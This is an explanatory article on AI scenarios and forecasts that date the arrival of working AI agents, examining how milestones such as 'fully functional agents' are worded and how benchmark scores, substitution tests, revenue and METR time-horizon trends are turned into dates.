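# How AI scenarios date the arrival of working agents, and how those dates have fared

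## What a dated AI scenario is

A dated AI scenario is a connected story about how artificial intelligence might develop that gives years or months for its main events. Researchers, investors and former employees of AI companies have been writing such stories since at least 2021, and the stories often include the arrival of working agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. A typical claim is "agents will be fully functional by 2027".

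A predicted date for "fully functional" agents is hard to check unless the prediction also specifies which agents it means, what tasks they must do and how reliably. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, describes both personal assistants that order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet and coding agents that take instructions over a chat program and change large amounts of code on their own. In its version of mid-2025, the assistants struggle to find users while the coding agents are already transforming a profession. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a much more capable agent that joins a company, learns the job like a new hire and works alone for weeks to finish a project. A program that books flights perfectly would fall far short of that. "Fully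 functional" could also describe either an agent that succeeds on half its attempts, with a person checking each one, or an agent that nobody needs to check.

The arrival date also depends on where agents have to be available. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has a model in January 2027 that is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but keeps it from the public. An OpenBrain engineer and an insurance clerk could honestly disagree that month about whether such agents existed.

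Even "by 2027" could mean by the start of the year or by its end. Aschenbrenner's headline puts artificial general intelligence (AGI, here an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer) "by 2027", while his calculation runs to the end of that year. Counting from early December 2026, the first reading leaves less than four weeks and the second almost thirteen months. The sentence also gives no probability, so "will" could mean 55% or 99%.

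A forecast that readers debated on the blog Astral Codex Ten fills some of these gaps. It gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but this still wasn't specific enough to bet on. One reader, willing in principle to bet against it, first wanted to know what counts as knowledge work, whether the 90% meant individual jobs or types of job, and what it means to "replace" a worker, though the forecast was only about what AI would be able to do. Another proposed bet, on whether unemployment among college graduates would pass 20% by the end of 2027, also shifted from AI's abilities to its effect on employment, and drew the objection that this was a different claim.

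### The main texts

Six texts contain much of the argument over these dates. The oldest, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), is a future history by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. It has one chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026, and in the 2026 chapter AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a 165-page essay (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024) that came out on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). Its headline claim is that models able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 are "strikingly plausible".

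In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis posted a set of predictions, *A Bear Case*, on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis does not claim exact timings but expects that in the 2030s the current kind of AI will still not have produced AGI or broad-scope agents.

*AI 2027* followed in April, a story in dated episodes by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. During 2027, its AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at all tasks.

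*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, came out the same month. It is an essay with no storyline. In slides for the essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

The newest scenario is a mock investment memo from CitriniResearch, widely known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The memo, whose inside title is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), appeared on 22 February 2026 but is dated 30 June 2028. Its narrator looks back on a crash that AI set off.

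### Two meanings of "bearish"

Investors call someone who expects prices to fall a bear. In writing about AI, the word has acquired two nearly opposite meanings.

Ruthenis's bear case is about the technology. Ruthenis argues that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots and agents, are good at problems whose solutions are in their training data and at close variants of those problems. Genuine agency, in this argument, requires staying on target long after a task has gone beyond any memorised template, and software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough. Ruthenis still considers the models very useful tools.

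Citrini grants nearly everything that Ruthenis denies. In the preface to its memo, it asks what happens if its optimism about AI "continues to be right...and what if that's actually bearish?" In the memo, agents do the work of expensive professionals, companies lay those people off and spend part of the savings on more AI, and the laid-off workers stop buying things. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

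So on "agents will be fully functional by 2027", Ruthenis's answer is roughly no. Citrini's is roughly yes, and the yes is what wrecks the economy. It helps to keep two plainer words for this: *sceptical* for expecting slow progress in AI, and *pessimistic* for expecting harm to the economy. A person can be either without the other. Narayanan is sceptical about speed and fairly calm about jobs. ("Everything will change yet mostly stay the same" is the slides' line on labour.)

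Ruthenis is doubtful about today's language models, but still expects somebody to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and expects that by default everyone will die within a year of that.

### Scenario and forecast

A scenario is a story that its authors may or may not think likely, whereas a forecast gives the probability of an event by a given date.

For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then supposed that it had all happened and wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on through 2026. He did this partly to learn something. Most stories start from an ending and work backwards, but a writer who goes forward one year at a time has to keep asking what would really happen next. Often a development seemed implausible to Kokotajlo, but he could think of nothing better and had to move on. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026),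 Lifland gives a related motive for AI 2027, saying the team didn't think good scenarios existed that played events all the way through.

Each step added to a year-by-year story like this makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8^10). An author can therefore think each step is likely and the whole story very unlikely. Kokotajlo expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the 2021 story, and he asked critics who would later hold the divergence against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

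Citrini states in the preface that the memo is not a prediction. Even so, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo, a self-published work of fiction, had helped cause that week's dip in share prices. Bloch (2026) replied in the same format with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, which borrows the memo's title, date and premise of abundant machine intelligence but opens with unemployment at 3.1%. Both stories are internally consistent, but at most one can come true, so a scenario's consistency is weak evidence that it will happen.

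There is still a good case for writing improbable scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, compares them with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This argument supports using scenarios for preparation, but it doesn't make their dates more accurate. A reader who wants to know when working agents will arrive needs a forecast, or a scenario published with an estimate of how likely its dates are.

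*AI 2027* is a hybrid of this sort. It calls itself a best guess, says that the guess is highly uncertain, and quantifies some of that uncertainty.

### What the date is a date of

A milestone is an event to which an author attaches a date. "Fully functional agents" is a badly specified milestone, and it can have at least two dates. The capability date is when a system able to do the work first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The adoption date is when a stated share of people or firms use such a system for that work. In *AI 2027*, January 2027 is a capability date for OpenBrain's new model, which does not yet have an adoption date for the public.

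Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction and add a stage for when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. They observe that AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast its economic effects. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Aschenbrenner likewise thinks AI that could do an AI researcher's job is plausible by 2027, but that regulation or social choices might easily slow its spread in medicine or law.

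Much of the disagreement between early and late dates disappears once each date is labeled correctly, but some remains. Ruthenis and Aschenbrenner, for example, both write about capability and still disagree.

An author who thinks a range of dates is possible also has to choose which one to print. It is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. The median is easy to confuse with the mode, the most likely single year. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years and "never". This forecaster could honestly report either 2027, the mode, or 2029, the median, which is the year the running total passes 50%.

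Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the year in the title of *AI 2027* was the most likely one, but that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about four futures in five would go more slowly.

When the AI Futures Project later published a new model, several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported a delay, though some of the apparent delay came from the change of statistic. The team's own *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls the comparison wrong but concedes that the older medians had never been prominent.

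The 2021 story had a similar problem. Its original title, which survives in a copy posted by kokotajlod (2021), was *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. A median is the middle of an ordered set, and whole histories, unlike dates, don't fall in any order. Kokotajlo actually claimed that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible, which is much closer to describing a mode.

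### Stress-testing a date

To stress-test a dated scenario is to change one of its assumptions at a time, leave the others alone and see how far the date moves, and afterwards to compare the date with events. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasts to go through both steps routinely, as climate models and economic projections do. (The phrase has another common use. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommends that policy-makers stress-test *policies* against a range of futures. There the scenarios are the testing equipment. Here they are the thing under test.)

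*AI 2027* describes AI advancing from research engineer to better than everyone in about twelve months, starting in January 2027, and treats a pace up to roughly five times slower or faster as plausible. With the same start date, a pace five times faster would end the advance by the middle of March 2027, less than ten months earlier than in the story, while a pace five times slower would delay the end by four years, to the end of 2031. This asymmetry is one reason a forecaster's median tends to fall later than the most likely year.

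Other assumptions are harder to quantify. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay on the assumptions behind slow timelines, asks in its subtitle what follows if AGI "Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower". If an agent can learn an ordinary job only by doing it in ordinary firms, some adoption has to happen before the capability date, and the two dates no longer follow a simple order of capability first and adoption second.

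The wording of the milestone can move a date further than any of these other assumptions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor."

Events test the easier parts of a scenario first. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their chapters for 2025 and 2026 are much better grounded than the rest, since those mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which they call inherently much less predictable. If the early chapters come true, that is good evidence about the trends but weaker evidence about "fully functional by 2027", because that date falls in the period for which they stop trusting the trends.

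## How a milestone such as "fully functional agents" is worded

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimates on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, switching to a different definition of "powerful" can easily double or triple the wait. "Fully functional" is at least as open to interpretation. Writers who predict when agents will arrive mostly tie the date to one of four things: a loose description, a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a claim that AI could replace some group of workers, or an economic quantity such as revenue.

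### Loose description

"Fully functional" is a loose description, and so is the best-known promise about agents. On 6 January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially" change companies' output, as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported. "First" could mean one agent at one company, and "materially" has no number attached. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, soon gave two modest examples, filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

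A year later Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, assumed the agents hadn't arrived. A defender of Altman could answer that by September 2025 customers were paying for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a rate of over $500 million a year, a figure given in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Altman's sentence doesn't settle which of them is right.

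The same thing happened when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 6 September 2026. Within hours, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus on that point, but adds that several of the ten requirements in one of Marcus's own bets are closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

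One advantage of loose descriptions is that they leave room for changes nobody thought to write a test for. Miessler, in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, was 85% sure that AGI had arrived with Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that a company can install and then treat like a knowledge worker. Miessler had always expected AGI to come from a product, not a change of model, and thinks the last step may have been just an integration. A benchmark for models could easily miss such a step, but a loose description gives a reader who disagrees with Miessler nothing to check.

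### Benchmark thresholds

Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they put numbers in the footnotes of *AI 2027*. One footnote, in the copy that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that agents in mid-2025 will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. According to the research group Epoch AI, this benchmark consists of 500 Python software problems drawn from real requests on the code-sharing site GitHub and checked for errors by human annotators. Anyone with access to an agent and some computing power can run it.

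That makes an 85% threshold about as checkable as a milestone can be, but readers still had to ask what "mid-2025" meant. A co-author explained in the discussion of *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) that it meant the end of August. The best score by then was 74.5%, so the forecast missed. Agents have since gone well past the threshold. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* (2026) reports a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

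The benchmark can't show whether software agents became fully functional between those two scores, because its problems are small and already written down, and most of a software engineer's work doesn't come in that form. Epoch AI makes the same criticism of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, because its tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

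Defining a milestone by a test score still leaves some of the vagueness, because the score depends partly on how the test is taken. OSWorld is a set of 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and *AI 2027* forecast a score of 65% on it for mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September 2025. Four days later, according to *Checking in on AI-2027*, a program built on GPT-5 reached 70% by making ten attempts at each task and picking one. That method works well on a practice machine, but it is less suitable for tasks such as buying a plane ticket, where each attempt could result in a real purchase.

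*AI 2027* also gives two figures for "human level" on OSWorld. One footnote puts a skilled non-expert at 70%, and a later one puts the same sort of person at 80%. The best score at the end of 2025, 72.6%, falls between the two.

Forecasters who insist on precisely worded milestones will also tend to choose milestones that AI reaches early. In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions about tasks that AI might do that year, and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but was nowhere near organising a 100-guest wedding. The two AI models that Cotra used as assistant judges disagreed about whether an agent had organised a child's birthday party: one answered that this had probably happened somewhere without anyone documenting it, and the other that it probably hadn't.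 Cotra called the result unclear. Cotra warns that the ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

A person can delegate a long job only to an agent that rarely goes wrong, and small error rates compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it finishes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

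The agent can return to a 90% success rate while still making mistakes. If it errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage.

By the same arithmetic, a milestone stated as a time horizon needs a success rate. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates, at 50% and 80% success. For the 99%-per-step agent, the 50% horizon is 69 steps (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5) and the 80% horizon is 22. The agent therefore meets a 69-step milestone set at 50% success when it is less than a third of the way to the same milestone set at 80%.

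How much later does the stricter date fall? In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months. If that rate holds and mistakes are equally likely at every step, the waits look like this:

| Success rate required | Longest task at 99% per step | Delay after the 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 steps | none |
| 80% | 22 steps | about 6½ months |
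| 90% | 10 steps | about 11 months |
| 99% | 1 step | about 2 years |

Real agents don't fail this evenly. Some tasks contain one step that an agent gets wrong every time, and others are long but tolerate errors. Still, the choice of success rate has already affected at least one forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes 0.6 years of a delay in its forecast to slower-than-expected progress on 80% horizons, and acknowledges that the calculation ignores Claude Opus 4.5's good result at 50%.

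Even 99% accuracy may be too low for an agent to count as "fully functional". At that rate, an agent that pays 1,000 invoices a month gets ten wrong, and somebody has to check all 1,000 unless the agent can identify those ten.

### Substitution tests

A substitution test defines the milestone by whether an employer would be better off with the AI than with the people it would replace, which avoids having to choose tasks and success rates. The AI Futures Project wrote the most carefully worded tests of this kind.

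The project defines its Automated Coder as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The AI qualifies if a present-day company with the AI and no human coders would move as fast as the same company with its human coders and no AI. It may use up to 5% of the company's computing power, so a system that needed half the company's chips to do the job would fail. Under a blunter version in the early 2026 update, the AI qualifies if the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

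A Superhuman AI Researcher must qualify as an Automated Coder and have excellent research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. With 1% of a company's computing power, it must match what the company would have if all its researchers were as good as its best. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the current shorthand, which is roughly that a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on the AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

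The Automated Coder test is much weaker than the phrase "full automation of coding" suggests, because human coders can still add a lot after it is met. Cotra calls AI *adequate* in a sector when the work would continue, if poorly, without people. Farm machinery has never been adequate in this sense, because it can't farm without them. AI reaches *parity* when losing it would hurt more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output, as it already does in chess. An Automated Coder is at parity, so its employer might still lose a great deal by laying off its engineers. Cotra's own earlier milestone for automating AI research was a bit stricter than parity. It required that firing all the technical staff slow progress by less than 25%, a threshold that Cotra calls "pretty arbitrary".

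Substitution tests are good at catching the parts of a job that nobody lists. If human engineers spend a third of their time working out what a colleague wanted, an AI that can't do this fails, even if no benchmark covers it. But companies are unlikely to dismiss their engineers to run the test, so outsiders have to trust insiders' estimates of the result. The comparison also gets more hypothetical every year, as fewer engineers work without AI.

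Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" applies the same idea to office work in general. *Situational Awareness* describes an AI that joins a company like a new hire, and can use its ordinary software and work alone for weeks. Oscar's *Summary of Situational Awareness* quotes him as telling readers to picture "an AI substitute for a remote worker" rather than just a much smarter ChatGPT. "Drop-in" means that the employer doesn't have to rebuild its work around the AI.

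Aschenbrenner's description is vivid but doesn't specify what would count as meeting it, as users of the prediction market Manifold found when they began trading on *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* The market pays out on "yes" if something that "roughly equates" to his description is publicly known by 24 December 2027, even if a company uses it only internally. Aschenbrenner decides whether it qualifies, or the market's creator does if he gives no verdict.

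Traders soon asked whether an AI software engineer would count or only a general-purpose worker, and whether a demonstration was enough or customers had to be able to rent the agent. One asked how much the odds depended on letting Aschenbrenner grade the prediction. Another, who had put the chance at about 60%, said it would fall to about 50% if the market's creator judged directly, a drop due to the choice of judge and not to a change in views about AI.

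The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which it describes as at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half the country's AI computing power. The three months make the test easier to meet, since an AI that needs that much preparation is not quite a "drop-in" worker.

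### Revenue and paid projects

Economic measures are based on what people pay for. The simplest is revenue, which can suggest a different pace of progress than a benchmark does. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast in *AI 2027*, but the scenario's SWE-bench forecast was too high.

Customers who keep paying are probably getting something for their money, which a benchmark score can't show. But revenue also comes from chatbots and from agents that need supervision. It also depends on prices. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, each unit of text the model writes costs 20% less than with its predecessor, so the same amount of work would bring in less revenue. The revenue figures also come from the companies, through filings, announcements or leaks.

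*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to actual work by using 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most were samples of past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include game development, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

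An agent gets the original brief and the client's files, and has to produce the finished work. Three people independently compare its work with the professional's and decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. A project passes if at least two of them decide that it does, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items on a list and still look unprofessional.

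In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%. Across the agents, about 18% of the deliverables included corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. In one case, an agent produced eight seconds of video for a project that required eight minutes. The successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

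The three judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did audit the passes, and they expect agreement to fall as agents' work gets more complex. The results therefore depend more on the judges when scores are higher.

The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results. That is much of what an employee does, so even a score of 100% wouldn't establish that an agent could hold down a job. The standard for a single project is high, though, because the agent has to match work that a specialist chose to sell as a sample, and a second freelancer would presumably fall short of it sometimes too.

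Outsiders can't easily rerun the test, because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that AI companies can't train on them. This keeps the score meaningful, but everyone else has to rely on the people who hold the projects.

Even an agent with a low automation rate can save money. The judges took 11.4 minutes on average to assess a piece of work that typically took a professional more than a day. A client who could check that quickly might let an agent try every project first and hire a person whenever it failed, though the client wouldn't have a professional's version to compare against, as the judges did. The paper's measure of such savings, "autoflation", overstates them because it counts an agent's cost only when it succeeds and leaves out the cost of checking.

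### The same systems under different tests

At the end of 2025, the best agents completed about 73% of OSWorld's simple computer tasks, which made them about as good as a skilled office worker on that test. On the Remote Labor Index, where the best score two months earlier was 2.5%, they were nearly useless. Judged by revenue, they were the basis of a large industry, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were taking in $30.4 billion a year.

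By November 2026 the scores had moved a long way, but the tests still disagreed. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.2 and three other models include a newer version of OSWorld, whose scores don't compare directly with those of 2025, and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1 | AutomationBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 51.4% | 41.3% |
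| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 42.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 41.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the OSWorld score for computer tasks rose by six points, while the score for freelance projects more than doubled. Compounding may partly explain the difference. If a freelance project were like eight OSWorld tasks in a row (a number chosen to fit Fable 5.2), Fable 5.2 would finish 40% of projects and Fable 5.1 would finish 24%, which is fairly close to its actual score. But the same calculation gives Opus 5.5 33% and GPT-6 Astra 16%, when their actual scores are nearly equal. OSWorld doesn't measure what a freelance project requires beyond a series of short computer tasks.

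### "Fully functional" in checkable words

"Agents will be fully functional by 2027" could be reworded as any of the following statements. They use the strict reading of "by 2027", which means by the end of 2026.

1. *By 31 December 2026, an AI agent will score at least 70% on the original OSWorld.* This was already true at the end of 2025. It covers short, well-specified chores, with a failure in roughly one of every four, so somebody still has to check the result.

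2. *By 31 December 2026, an agent on general sale will complete at least half the projects in the Remote Labor Index as well as the professional did, without human help.* In early December 2026 this was false, with Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. On the looser reading of "by 2027", agents have another year to find nine points, after gaining almost 39 in the past thirteen months.

3. *By 31 December 2026, some AI, public or secret, will be able to do 95% of America's remote jobs after three months' preparation.* This was almost certainly false too. On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, still gave such a system only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. An outsider can't be as sure of this verdict as of the other two, because a company could have the system and not say so.

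## How a trend in AI capability is turned into a date

A forecaster can date a measurable milestone by drawing a line through past measurements and extending it until it reaches the milestone. For agents, forecasters have usually used METR's time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks include picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds, and rewriting a program that tests stock trades so that it runs 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

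Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's results:

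P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting finds the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent's 80% horizon is five times shorter, the curve gives it a 64% chance of success on a task half as long as its 50% horizon, 36% on one twice as long and 12% on one ten times as long.

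The last step is to plot the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, gives four minutes for GPT-4, and Kwa and colleagues measured 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. On their fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, a little under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

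With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) got almost the same doubling time for the whole period, 196.5 days, but only 130.8 days for models released since 2023. Some writers therefore use a doubling time of seven months and others use four. Both figures come from METR and differ mainly in how far back the trend line starts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take a two-hour horizon to mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to the paper. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third,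 failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human hours also come from professionals whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried some repairs from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. By that ratio, two hours of a contractor's work could take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

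### The formula

If the doubling time stays constant, the date follows from three numbers:

date = today + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present value)

The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the current one. Suppose that agents have a two-hour horizon and the milestone is 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That is a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). The wait is 40 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 70 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from August 2025, when METR published its GPT-5 estimate of slightly over two hours, agents would reach the milestone in December 2028 at the faster rate and June 2031 at the slower one.

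Changing the target has a much smaller effect. Raising it from one working year to three adds 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one. Errors in measuring the current horizon also have a small effect, because the date depends on the horizon's logarithm. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the forecast date moves later by one doubling time.

But some of the uncertainties about the present value are large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how uncertainty in the human times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with what OpenAI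 and Google had reported about AI in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

In the example with a 40-month wait, these changes would have the following effects:

| Change to the calculation | Added wait |
|---|---|
| Doubling time of 7 months instead of 4 | 30 months |
| Target of three working years instead of one | 6 months |
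| Present horizon 2.3 times too high | 5 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 8–10 months |
| Hours of a maintainer instead of a contractor | 9–17 months |
| Horizons in company research, by Naam's ratios | 20–21 months |

The figure in the row for 80% success is a little higher than the 6½ months an agent with a constant error rate would need. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the real gap at two doublings, or 14 months at the older pace.

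The 20-month delay in the last row is the most serious challenge to METR-based dates, and it may be too short. It assumes that horizons in real research are shorter but grow just as fast. Naam argues that they also grow more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much less between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the assumed doubling time is too short, and the delay is much longer than 20 months. However, four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and the data come from only two companies.

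METR's measurements have become less useful as a starting point because its tasks are too easy for the newest models. METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working year in 35 months from the bottom of that interval and in 20 months from the top. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

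*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, leaves out the newest models, those with METR time horizons above 16 hours. It then extends the trend line to estimate when models will reach horizons of a workday, a week, a month and a year. It gives a range for each date by resampling the models 10,000 times, but the range doesn't cover errors from METR's choice of tasks. The paper calls its dates an extrapolation and "not a forecast of product replacement".

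Leaving out the newest models makes it harder to notice a change in the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons were by then growing tenfold a year, plots a 3.5-month doubling time alongside a possible return to seven months by the end of 2026. Both lines fit the earlier data equally well.

### Curves that get steeper

A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on METR's chart. The AI Futures Project thinks the line will probably bend upwards, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Forecasters call this kind of curve superexponential.

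In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives two reasons why the doublings should speed up at some point. The first is that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length. Its success rate would then stay above 50% however long the task, so its horizon would be infinite, which a curve with a constant doubling time can never reach. The second is that going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires learning many new skills, whereas an AI that can already manage a 100-year project needs few more for a 500-year one. Lifland admits he has had trouble stating this second argument formally.

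The first argument is persuasive if one accepts that AI will surpass people at everything, but it doesn't indicate when doubling times will start to shorten. Past data are mixed. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, one kind of superexponential. Epoch AI later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's, and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models. A single drop in doubling time from seven months to four is an acceleration, but it isn't evidence that the doubling time will keep falling.

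The amount of bending makes a large difference to the date. Suppose again that horizons start at two hours and that the first doubling takes four months:

| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Horizon reaches a working year after | Horizon becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 months | never |
| 1% | 38 months | 400 months |
| 5% | 32 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 26 months | 40 months |

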